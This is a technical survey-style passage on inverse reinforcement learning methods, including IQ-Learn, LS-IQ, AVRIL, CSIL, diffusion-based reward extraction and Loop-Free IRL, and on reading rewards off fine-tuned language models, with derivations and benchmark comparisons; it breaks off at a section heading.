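Maximum-entropy IRL needs a nested loop because each round has to solve for the soft Q-function that matches the current reward. Recovering the reward from a soft Q-function takes one subtraction, $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, and the Q-function also determines the policy. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the search over rewards and policies with a search over Q-functions alone.

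### From two unknowns to one

Garg and colleagues start from IRL as a contest between a reward and a policy. They set the temperature to 1 and use a plain entropy bonus with no reference policy:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

Here $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the expert's and the learner's discounted frequencies, as for GAIL, but scaled to add up to one. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's average entropy, and the regulariser $\psi(r)$ penalises unwanted rewards, such as very large ones.

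For any policy $\pi$ and any function $Q$, define

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and $\gamma<1$, every reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$. Replacing $r$ with $r_Q$ therefore neither loses a reward nor adds one. After the replacement, the best policy for a fixed $Q$ is already known. It is the soft-optimal policy $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The learner's reward and entropy terms also collapse, because each step contributes $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ on average and the sum telescopes to the value of the starting state. With a squared penalty of strength $c$ on the expert's actions, the whole problem becomes maximising

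$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[r_Q-c\,r_Q^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Apart from the penalty and a constant factor, this is the maximum-entropy log-likelihood from the previous section. $J$ is concave in $Q$, and its single maximum gives the same reward and policy as the original contest. This is guaranteed when $Q$ can take any value at every state and action, but not when $J$ is optimized over the weights of a neural network.

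With a small set of actions, the training loop draws some transitions, computes $V$ exactly by summing over actions, and takes a gradient step on $J$. With continuous actions, such as a robot's, $V$ can't be computed this way, so a second network represents the policy. Training then alternates between a step on $Q$ and a step that moves the policy towards $\pi_Q$. Garg and colleagues implemented this by adding about 15 lines to standard reinforcement learning code.

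Estimating $V(s_0)$ from starting states alone led to overfitting. The online version instead averages $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over transitions drawn half from the expert and half from the learner's own experience. The offline version uses only the expert's transitions.

After training, a separate calculation gives the reward. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, and averaging this over the possible next states gives $r_Q(s,a)$. Calculating an action's reward therefore requires knowing where the action leads, from observation or from a model of the environment.

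### Behavioural cloning plus a penalty

The telescoping sum holds for the expert's frequencies as well as the learner's, so the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over expert transitions can replace the starting-state term. The two terms in $V(s')$ then cancel:

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[r_Q^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[r_Q^2\big].$$

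With $c=0$, only the log-likelihood of the expert's actions remains, which is the objective of behavioural cloning. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, write IQ-Learn without the penalty before extending it to teams of agents. For a single agent, the objective in that form equals the behavioural cloning objective in expectation.

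Cloning does not determine the reward. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state changes neither the policy nor the likelihood of the demonstrations, but it changes $V$ in that state, and therefore the rewards of actions taken there and of actions that lead there.

A small example with $\gamma=\beta=1$ makes this concrete. At $s_0$ the expert takes action L, which ends the episode, with probability 0.2, and action R, which leads to $s_1$, with probability 0.8. At $s_1$ the expert picks each of two actions half the time, and both end the episode. Setting $V=0$ everywhere makes each reward the logarithm of the action's probability:

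| Action | Expert's probability | Reward with $V=0$ | Reward with the smallest average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at $s_0$ | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.46 |
| R at $s_0$ | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.12 |
| First action at $s_1$ | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.12 |
| Second action at $s_1$ | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.12 |

The last column shows the effect of a very weak penalty, which leaves the policy at the expert's probabilities and chooses, among the rewards that fit them, the one with the smallest mean square on the demonstrations. The expert's behaviour is soft-optimal under both columns. In both, a route through $s_1$ earns $\log 2\approx0.69$ more in total than L, because the expert takes each such route with probability 0.4, twice as often as L. But the reward for R is negative in one column and positive in the other, so the sign of a single reward depends on the regulariser.

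A stronger penalty also changes the policy. Garg and colleagues' analysis implies that at the optimum

$$r_Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{2c}\left(1-\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}\right).$$

If the policy matched the expert exactly, this reward would be zero everywhere, like the reward from GAIL's final classifier. IQ-Learn keeps a usable reward because its policy doesn't quite match the expert, and a small $c$ magnifies the remaining difference.

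The penalty also makes training use information about where actions lead, which cloning does not use. Keeping $r_Q$ small means keeping $Q(s,a)$ close to $\gamma V(s')$, so what the network learns about one state affects the states before it. Training on one demonstration of CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) converged with $\gamma=0.99$, but when Garg and colleagues set $\gamma=0$ to remove this link, training became unstable and returns decayed.

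A second experiment also tested the benefit of practice. The expert's single recorded trajectory did not include a state that the learner reached half the time. Cloning scored 54 out of 100 because it had no expert action to copy in that state, while online IQ-Learn scored 100 after finding an action that led back to the expert's path.

Random transitions make the penalty harder to estimate, because its formula squares an average over next states and a log usually contains only one next state for each action. Kang shows that squaring a single-sample estimate adds a variance term. For IQ-Learn this term is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$, so training favours Q-functions whose values vary little across the possible next states, regardless of what the expert wanted. The term is zero when each action has only one possible outcome.

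### Imitation scores and recovered rewards

Garg and colleagues tested the online version on simulated robots, giving each method one expert demonstration. The average returns included:

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
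| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The gap is largest on the humanoid, where the adversarial methods barely learned to move. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn nearly matched the expert's score on Pong (19 against 21) but scored well below it on BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295). In the offline setting, IQ-Learn needed only one demonstration to reach expert performance on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum. But Zeng, Li and colleagues found the method unstable in their offline experiments.

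Garg and colleagues checked the recovered rewards by measuring their correlation with the simulator's true rewards. The correlation was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, the same test gave 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, which trains a soft Q-function on a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the learner's. The Hopper figures compare episode totals. This is a lenient test because shaping terms largely cancel in the sum, so a total can be accurate even when the rewards of individual steps are not.

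In a grid world small enough for classical maximum-entropy IRL to solve, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to that method's and ran more than three times faster.

### Bounding the reward

The formula for the optimal reward has no lower limit. Where the learner often goes and the expert rarely does, $d_\pi/d_E$ becomes very large and the reward very negative. In continuous control, Garg and colleagues' code avoided the resulting instability by penalising the reward on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's, which their derivation did not cover. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. With equal weight on the two sources, the optimal reward becomes

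$$r^\star(s,a)=\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$.

Completing the square shows what training now aims for. On expert data the objective contains

$$r_Q-\tfrac{c}{2}r_Q^2=\tfrac{1}{2c}-\tfrac{c}{2}\big(r_Q-\tfrac1c\big)^2,$$

and on the learner's data the same expression with the sign of $r_Q$ reversed. Training therefore pulls the implicit reward towards $1/c$ on expert transitions and towards $-1/c$ on the learner's. This is least-squares regression with two fixed targets, close to SQIL's use of 1 and 0.

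The fixed targets exposed a mistake in IQ-Learn, which gave the final state of an episode a value of zero. With $c=1$, the learner's target is −1 at every step, so it can avoid further losses by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. Al-Hafez and colleagues instead treat the final state as if its reward continued forever, which makes it worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to the learner, or −100 at $\gamma=0.99$. In a toy task where entering a red area ended the episode, the learner did not consistently reach its goal under the original rule, but it solved the task under the corrected one.

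LS-IQ also replaces the estimated target for the expert's Q-values with the constant $1/(c(1-\gamma))$, the discounted value of receiving a reward of $1/c$ at every step forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this change departs from the original objective and has only an intuitive justification, but it improved performance significantly. On simulated robots, including a model of the humanoid Atlas, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. One version of IQ-Learn did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where a fall can end the episode early. Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned two of LS-IQ's settings separately for each robot but mostly kept the published settings for the other methods, which may account for some of LS-IQ's lead.

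These repairs improve the policy more than they improve the recovered reward. If training reached its targets, every demonstrated action would have the same Q-value and the same reward, so the reward could not show which parts of the demonstrations mattered to the expert. *RIZE* (2025) also builds on the squared penalty and adds adaptive regularisation.

### The same loss for language models

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rederived IQ-Learn for text. Since $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$, the loss for each demonstrated token is

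$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+c\,\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

The first term is ordinary SFT, and setting $c=0$ removes the second. The next state is the text with the new token added, so the bias from random transitions disappears.

The method also needs no extra network. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns these into probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so SFT does not use that constant. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the logits as Q-values and compute $V$ from them. The penalty then determines the constant and ties each token's logits to the next token's.

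On T5-base, the smallest model profiled, an offline update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL. On the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL, it took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for SFT.

Wulfmeier and colleagues found that IQ-Learn made small gains over SFT in summarisation and grade-school mathematics with T5 models, and larger gains in output diversity. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also increased diversity, but greatly reduced accuracy. With Google's PaLM2 models, IQ-Learn's advantage appeared mainly at low sampling temperatures, where the model favours its most likely tokens. On the smallest subsets of the summarisation data, SFT overfitted badly but IQ-Learn did not.

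Letting the model train on its own samples increased diversity further but barely changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small effect on accuracy to a language model's inability to remove a token once it has generated it. A robot that drifts off course, by contrast, can practise getting back.

Training on the model's own samples mattered more for the reward than for text quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues added up $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ over each sampled response and measured the rank correlation between these totals and standard quality measures. The correlation was 0.64 with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, on the TLDR summarisation dataset, 0.43 with the translation score BLEU, and 0.17 with the correctness of mathematical answers. Rewards from SFT models had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The IQ-Learn rewards came from the online version, in which model samples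 made up a tenth of the data. Without such samples, the correlations were not consistent across tasks. The offline loss, which takes less compute, is therefore enough to improve text quality but not to produce a dependable reward.

SFT's token probabilities may still contain information about quality despite the near-zero result, because the summed reward also includes $V$, which SFT leaves arbitrary and which can differ from prompt to prompt.

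### Evaluating the reward away from the demonstrations

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shortly before IQ-Learn appeared. They argue that an implicit reward learned offline can be evaluated only at points in the demonstrations, and only approximately even there, so it does little to explain the expert. Their main example is intensive care, where hospital records show what happened to a patient whom doctors put on a ventilator, but not what would have happened to the same patient without it. Computing $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ for the treatment the doctors rejected requires that missing next state.

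The objection is weaker for text, where the next state is known for any token. But the Q-values of unfamiliar text may still be wrong, because the network wasn't trained on similar text.

Chan and van der Schaar's alternative, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), trains an explicit reward network alongside the Q-function. For each state and action, the reward network outputs a bell curve $q_\phi$ with a mean and a variance, so it reports an uncertainty as well as an estimate. Both networks maximise one objective, summed over the logged transitions:

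$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big).$$

The first term is behavioural cloning, with a policy computed from $Q_\theta$. The KL term keeps the reward close to a standard normal prior $p$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, connects the networks by requiring the reward implied by $Q_\theta$ to be likely under the reward network. $Q_\theta$ is a Q-function without an entropy bonus, and $a'$ is the next action in the log.

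AVRIL is closely related to IQ-Learn. Chan and van der Schaar prove that if the mean reward equals the implied reward, the KL term becomes half the square of $Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$ plus a function of the variance. This matches IQ-Learn's squared penalty, except that the next action's Q-value replaces the soft value. AVRIL mainly adds a reward network that can be queried without a next state.

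On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the task was to predict whether doctors would ventilate a patient and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy in both versions, but the margins were small. On ventilation alone, all seven methods, including plain behavioral cloning, scored between 0.904 and 0.920 on area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality.

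The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Chan and van der Schaar trained a new policy offline on this reward, and it did well, though not quite as well as AVRIL's own policy. Garg and colleagues later found that offline IQ-Learn imitated the expert better than AVRIL from the same number of demonstrations on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. AVRIL's explicit reward network therefore helped with interpretation but gave no advantage in imitation on these three tasks.

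The reward can be queried for any state, but it may be inaccurate for states the demonstrations don't cover. In a grid world, AVRIL's uncertainty was highest in the squares the expert had not visited, which is a useful warning to anyone interpreting the reward. But that experiment stored a separate value for each square. A neural network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar patients, and both its reward and its uncertainty estimate may be wrong for them.

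Garg and colleagues also suggest learning an explicit reward model from IQ-Learn's Q-function after training. One way is to compute $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ for every recorded transition and fit a network $R(s,a)$ to the results by least squares. Random next states do not bias this fit, because the Q-function stays fixed and the best fit is the average over next states, which is $r_Q(s,a)$.

Distillation removes the need to supply a next state, which answers one part of Chan and van der Schaar's objection. The other part remains because the new network has learned nothing about treatments or situations missing from the log. When the learner can practice, its own transitions can fill some of those gaps. The distilled reward also still depends on the dynamics of the environment that produced the data. Garg and colleagues give this as a limitation of IQ-Learn when its reward is transferred to another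 environment.

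## Reading the reward off a cloned robot policy

A cloned policy is already optimal for the reward computed from its log-ratio to a reference policy, so training it on that reward should not change it. Watson and colleagues avoid this problem in Coherent Soft Imitation Learning (CSIL) by running reinforcement learning at a lower temperature than the one in the reward formula.

### Training a clone on its own log-ratio

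Write $\pi_1$ for the cloned policy and $\mu$ for the reference policy, which is uniform in CSIL's reward $\tilde r=\beta\log(\pi_1/\mu)$. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns this reward while paying a penalty of strength $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ for departing from $\mu$. In any state, the average score of $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\tilde r]-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)+(\beta-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

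If the two temperatures are equal, the last term disappears and the clone is the best policy, because its divergence from itself is zero. If $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is lower, the last term rewards decisive choices. At the junction where the clone takes the better exit 73% of the time, halving the temperature raises the share to 88%.

If the expert was soft-optimal and the clone is exact, the log-ratio differs from the expert's reward only by shaping, which does not change the best policy at any temperature. The refined policy is therefore what the expert would do with less randomness, and it can outperform the demonstrations.

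Real demonstrations leave out many states, and most of CSIL's design deals with those. The clone is meant to revert to the uniform policy wherever it has no data. The reward is then positive for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in states without data. With $\beta=1$, a car gets no reward on an unfamiliar street but averages about 0.64 per junction on a road where the clone picks one of two exits 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach the car to return to familiar roads, which cloning alone did not. As a side effect, the average reward is highest where the expert was most predictable, whether or not the expert valued being there.

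A tabular policy easily falls back to uniform where it has no data, but a neural network doesn't. Watson and colleagues found that standard policy networks typically pushed actions to their limits away from the data, which makes the log-ratios there arbitrary. They gave the network a wide final layer of periodic functions, so that its predictions return approximately to the prior in unfamiliar states. To correct the remaining error, they also adjusted the reward during reinforcement learning, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on the learner's own experience. Maximum-entropy IRL learns its reward from the same contrast, so in continuous control CSIL brings back the loop between reward and policy updates, but starts from a good reward and a good policy. The adjustment helped most when there were few demonstrations.

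The practical algorithm also differs from the theory in its penalty. Penalising departures from the uniform policy made training diverge, so Watson and colleagues penalised departures from the clone instead. The reward and the penalty then both favour the clone's most likely actions, so the clone is no longer the exact optimum, even at equal temperatures.

Tasks that end on success caused a further problem. CSIL's rewards are typically positive, so a robot can earn more by delaying success. Watson and colleagues subtracted an upper bound from the reward so that every step was penalized. Subtracting a constant would not change which policy is best if all episodes had the same length, but here it makes finishing sooner more rewarding than delaying. The resulting reward did at least as well as a constant penalty per step, and its advantage was clearest with few demonstrations, so the log-ratio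 was contributing more than an incentive to finish quickly.

### Where the refined clone improves

The cleanest test used two small decision problems with known dynamics, which avoids errors from neural networks. In one problem, the agent can start anywhere and there are several goals. The other has a single start, a single goal and a forbidden state with a large negative reward. Watson and colleagues trained each method under normal conditions, then tested it both under those conditions and with a random "wind" that pushed the agent off course.

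| Method | Several goals | Several goals, wind | One goal | One goal, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.251 | 0.111 | 1.131 | 0.036 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.244 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| CSIL | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| Expert | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |

With one goal and no wind, the clone already matches the expert. Wind blows it into states that the demonstrations missed, and its score drops almost to zero, while CSIL keeps most of the expert's score. GAIL does about as well as CSIL in all four columns, so CSIL's advantage over GAIL in this test is its simplicity.

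On simulated walking robots, CSIL roughly matched the best competing method. With a 27-dimensional robot hand, it matched or beat cloning, while the adversarial methods struggled. It also often needed less experience than an algorithm that had both the demonstrations and the true reward. IQ-Learn, by contrast, got little or no lasting benefit from starting with a cloned policy. The published scores are each method's best during training, so they may hide later instability.

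Results were weaker when the extra experience came from a fixed log. No method solved the walking tasks from a few demonstrations, though DemoDICE and SMODICE, two offline methods that train a classifier as their reward, performed strongly with that few. CSIL became competitive with more demonstrations, partly because the cloned policy improved.

Watson and colleagues could not predict when a clone would supply a usable reward. CSIL solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, where the clone alone was ineffective. But when a clone trained on plenty of human demonstrations failed to fit a nut onto a peg using camera images, CSIL failed too. Too little data seems to be the easier problem, since practice can make up for states missing from the demonstrations. If the clone is wrong about states that were in the demonstrations, its reward contains the same mistake.

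### Comparing two diffusion models

CSIL needs a policy whose probabilities are easy to compute, such as a bell curve over steering angles. Many robot policies are now diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action or a planned trajectory through many small corrections. Their probabilities are hard to compute. What the network does learn is the score, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which is the direction in which a noisy sample $x$ should move to become more likely. (This score is a direction, not a grade.)

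The gradient of a log-ratio is the difference between two scores. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, use this to recover a reward from a base model trained on undirected or low-quality trajectories and an expert model trained on good ones. They fit a network $\rho$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\rho(x)-\big(s_{\text{expert}}(x)-s_{\text{base}}(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

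where $x$ is a whole trajectory with some noise added, and $s_{\text{expert}}$ and $s_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' scores. With exact scores, the solution at each noise level is unique up to one additive constant. Trained networks make errors, and the difference between their outputs may not be the gradient of any function, so the method finds the function whose gradient comes closest. Neither policy needs further training, and the method needs no access to the environment.

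The result is a relative reward, which describes only how the expert's trajectories differ from the base model's. If both models avoid walls equally well, avoiding walls adds nothing to the reward.

Nuti and colleagues tested this in four mazes. The base model had learned from trips between random points, and each expert model from trips to one fixed goal. Across 160 trained reward functions, the reward peaked within one grid cell of the true goal 78% of the time. They then trained new agents from scratch on the extracted rewards. Depending on the maze, these agents scored 65% to 82% as high as agents trained on the true reward, averaging 74%. The extracted reward can therefore train a new policy from scratch, though the new agents worked in the same mazes that had supplied the data.

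In tests on simulated walking robots, the reward's gradient was used to steer a weak base model as it generated plans. The average score over three robots rose from 27.8 to 32.4, mostly because Walker2d's score rose from 28.2 to 38.4. Steering with a classifier trained to tell expert from base trajectories left the average at 27.8. The reward also worked on a stronger base model that had not been used to learn it, raising the average from 71.4 to 78.8. The classifier raised that model's average to 75.7 and did slightly better than the reward on one of the three robots.

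The same procedure works outside robotics, even when no agent is pursuing a goal. Nuti and colleagues compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version modified to avoid harmful content. Using the extracted reward, they could tell the two models' images apart with over 90% accuracy.

### One pass from policy to reward

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, need only one diffusion policy. It models the expert's actions in each state, and the reference policy $\mu$ is a simple distribution chosen in advance, usually uniform. Differentiating the soft-optimal policy equation with respect to the action removes $V(s)$, which does not depend on the action:

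$$\nabla_a Q(s,a)=\beta\,\big(\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\nabla_a\log\mu(a\mid s)\big).$$

The diffusion policy gives the first gradient on the right, at least close to the expert's actions. The second gradient is zero when the reference is uniform. The procedure then trains a Q-network so that its gradient matches the right-hand side.

Suppose that in some state the expert's steering angle is normally distributed with mean 2 degrees and standard deviation 1 degree. The score at angle $a$ is $2-a$. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, $Q$ must be $-(a-2)^2/2$ plus a constant that the score does not determine, so steering at 4 degrees is worth 2 less than steering at 2 degrees.

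Chen and colleagues add a second term to this training that pushes each demonstrated action's Q-value above those of slightly altered actions by a fixed margin. The soft-optimal model does not imply such a margin, since a soft-optimal driver sometimes steers at 4 degrees when 3 would be better. The term anchors the Q-function around the demonstrations but can conflict with the gradients.

The next step is to find the soft value. With continuous actions, the average of $e^{Q/\beta}$ has no simple formula, so a second network learns the value $v$ that minimises

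$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{z}-z-1\big],\qquad z=\frac{Q(s,a)-v}{\beta}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[e^{(Q-v)/\beta}]=1$, and the only solution is the soft value $V(s)$.

The unknown constant can differ from state to state, so a third network learns an offset $b(s)$. Adding it to both $Q$ and $V$ gives the implied reward

$$Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\big(V(s')+b(s')\big).$$

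The offset enters the implied reward as $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$, which is a shaping term, and the expert's actions cannot determine it. Chen and colleagues choose the offset that keeps the squared implied rewards small, much as IQ-Learn's penalty does. They also require values to be zero in absorbing states, where an episode has ended. This fixes the offset at the end of an episode, but elsewhere it depends mainly on the preference for small rewards.

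The last step refits $V$ to the adjusted Q-function, computes the implied rewards, clips extreme values and distils them into a reward network, as Garg and colleagues suggested for IQ-Learn. Each step runs once, using the frozen output of the steps before it. Training is offline, but it requires a log of the reference policy's behaviour as well as the demonstrations.

Loop-Free IRL shares features with both implicit-reward methods and separate pipelines. It produces an explicit reward network, which anyone can use to train a new policy. But it uses a formula to compute that network's training targets from a previously cloned policy, and it doesn't train any policy on the reward until the reward is finished.

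The derivation can fail when the expert has two distinct ways of acting. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient determines $Q$ up to a constant within a connected range of actions where the score is reliable. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left or on the right but never steer straight at it, the data contain almost no reliable gradients between the two. Each side could then have its own constant, and a single offset per state can't correct the difference.

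### Correlations and run times

Chen and colleagues compared Loop-Free IRL with eight other methods on six tasks, averaging five runs. Three tasks were mazes of increasing size. The others were operating objects in a simulated kitchen, turning a pen with a robot hand, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. They measured how well each learned reward correlated with the environment's true reward on the same sample of states and actions. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two rewards follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings.

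| Method | Mean Pearson | Mean Spearman | Hours, smallest maze | Hours, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-Free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| ML-IRL (online) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 9.76 | 18.42 |
| DIFO (adversarial, with a diffusion model) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 2.47 | 7.40 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL (adversarial, with a diffusion model) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.70 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.88 | 13.72 |
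| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 3.09 | 6.83 |

Loop-Free IRL had the highest Pearson correlation on five tasks and the highest Spearman correlation on five. DIFO had a higher Pearson correlation on block pushing (0.83 against 0.72), and DRAIL had a slightly higher Spearman correlation in the medium maze. Loop-Free IRL's lead is more notable because it trained offline, while AIRL, IQ-Learn and the two diffusion-based adversarial methods, DIFO and DRAIL, could practise in the environment during training.

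Loop-Free IRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor on each task, counting the time to train the diffusion policy, and 2.1 to 4.9 times as fast when a diffusion policy was already available. Each method was timed on processing a fixed amount of training data, so these figures don't show how long each one needs to reach a given quality. They also cover only the time to learn the reward. After Loop-Free IRL, someone who wants a policy that maximises the reward still has to run reinforcement learning, whereas AIRL and IQ-Learn produce a policy while learning the reward.

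The correlations are harder to interpret than the run times, because shaping can change a correlation without changing the best behaviour. For example, in a corridor four steps long, the true reward might be 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step. A shaped version gives 0.25 for each step forward and −0.25 for each step back. The same policies are best under both rewards, but the Pearson correlation over the seven possible steps is only 0.35. IQ-Learn's 0.53 could therefore come from a poor reward or from a good reward with different shaping. The higher correlations in its original paper came from other tasks, and some compared episode totals, which is a more lenient test. Part of Loop-Free IRL's lead may likewise arise only because its bias toward small rewards suits these six environments.

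Training new policies on the recovered rewards avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues did this for the mazes and the kitchen, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. Loop-Free IRL's rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most cases. But at the default settings, the new policies' success rate was 98% in the smallest maze and only 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one.

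Removing the offset made results worse on all the tasks where Chen and colleagues tried it. Shaping terms like the offset are guaranteed not to change the best policy, but training may not find that policy, and some shaping terms make it much easier to find than others. The guarantee also requires the shaping function to be zero where an episode ends. Without the offset, the recovered values at those states may be far from zero, which rewards or penalizes the policy for finishing. CSIL needed its negative rewards to deal with a similar incentive.

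Chen and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, giving each the same number of demonstrations and the same step budget. This is standard practice, but their sensitivity tests show that settings can matter a lot. In the smallest maze, Loop-Free IRL's success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. Multiplying the diffusion noise by eight lowered the rate to 68%, because the score then describes actions too far from the expert's. A competing method run at an unsuitable setting could lose as much.

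The choice of reference policy also affected returns, and demonstrations alone aren't enough to determine which reference is right. When Chen and colleagues replaced the uniform reference with an untrained policy network, returns fell from 285 to 208 on a swimming robot but rose from 3,414 to 3,868 on the hopper.

The eight methods used for comparison did not include CSIL or the diffusion policy on its own. The experiments therefore don't show whether matching gradients gives a better reward than a plain log-ratio, or whether a policy trained on the recovered reward does better than the cloned policy from which that reward was recovered.

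Loop-Free IRL also depends on having enough demonstrations. The main experiments used 2,000 for each maze, 200 each for the pen and the block, and 19 for the kitchen. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues kept half of the demonstrations and fell further with a quarter. They attribute this to the Q-network, which learns from small changes around demonstrated actions and so has less to learn from when there are fewer of them.

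## Reading the reward off a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning for text, so the link between cloning and IQ-Learn also applies to it. In 2025, three groups of researchers used this link to argue that an ordinary language model already has a usable reward in its token probabilities. A reward is easier to read off a language model than off a diffusion policy, because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token at each step.

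### Why fine-tuning also fits a Q-function

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) work through the equivalence for text in *Beyond Imitation*. They treat the model's logits as Q-values, with no discount, a temperature of 1, and a value of zero once the answer has ended at step $T$.

Without its penalty, IQ-Learn maximises the average over the demonstrations of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)-V(s_0).$$

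Each bracket is the implied reward of one token. Since $V(s_T)=0$, the subtracted values are $V(s_0)$ to $V(s_{T-1})$, one for each token. The expression therefore equals $\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. This is the log-probability of the demonstration, which SFT maximises.

For a single token, the reward formula from the first section becomes

$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

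A token's log-probability is therefore its implied reward plus a shaping term. This holds whoever wrote the demonstrations, and even for an untrained network.

Cloning does not determine the level of the Q-values in each state, so the same policy can imply different rewards for individual tokens. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France and has only two candidate tokens at each step. The first token is "Paris" with logit 5 or "Lyon" with logit 3, so $V(s_0)=5.13$. After "Paris", the model either ends the answer or adds a comma, both with logit 4, so the value of that state is 4.69. The implied rewards are 0.31 for "Paris" and 4 for ending the answer, a total of 4.31. Adding 10 to both logits after "Paris" leaves the probabilities and the SFT loss unchanged but changes the rewards to −9.69 and 14, which still total 4.31.

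Adding 10 to both of the first token's logits would also change the total, but by the same amount for every answer to that prompt.

### Adding a reference model

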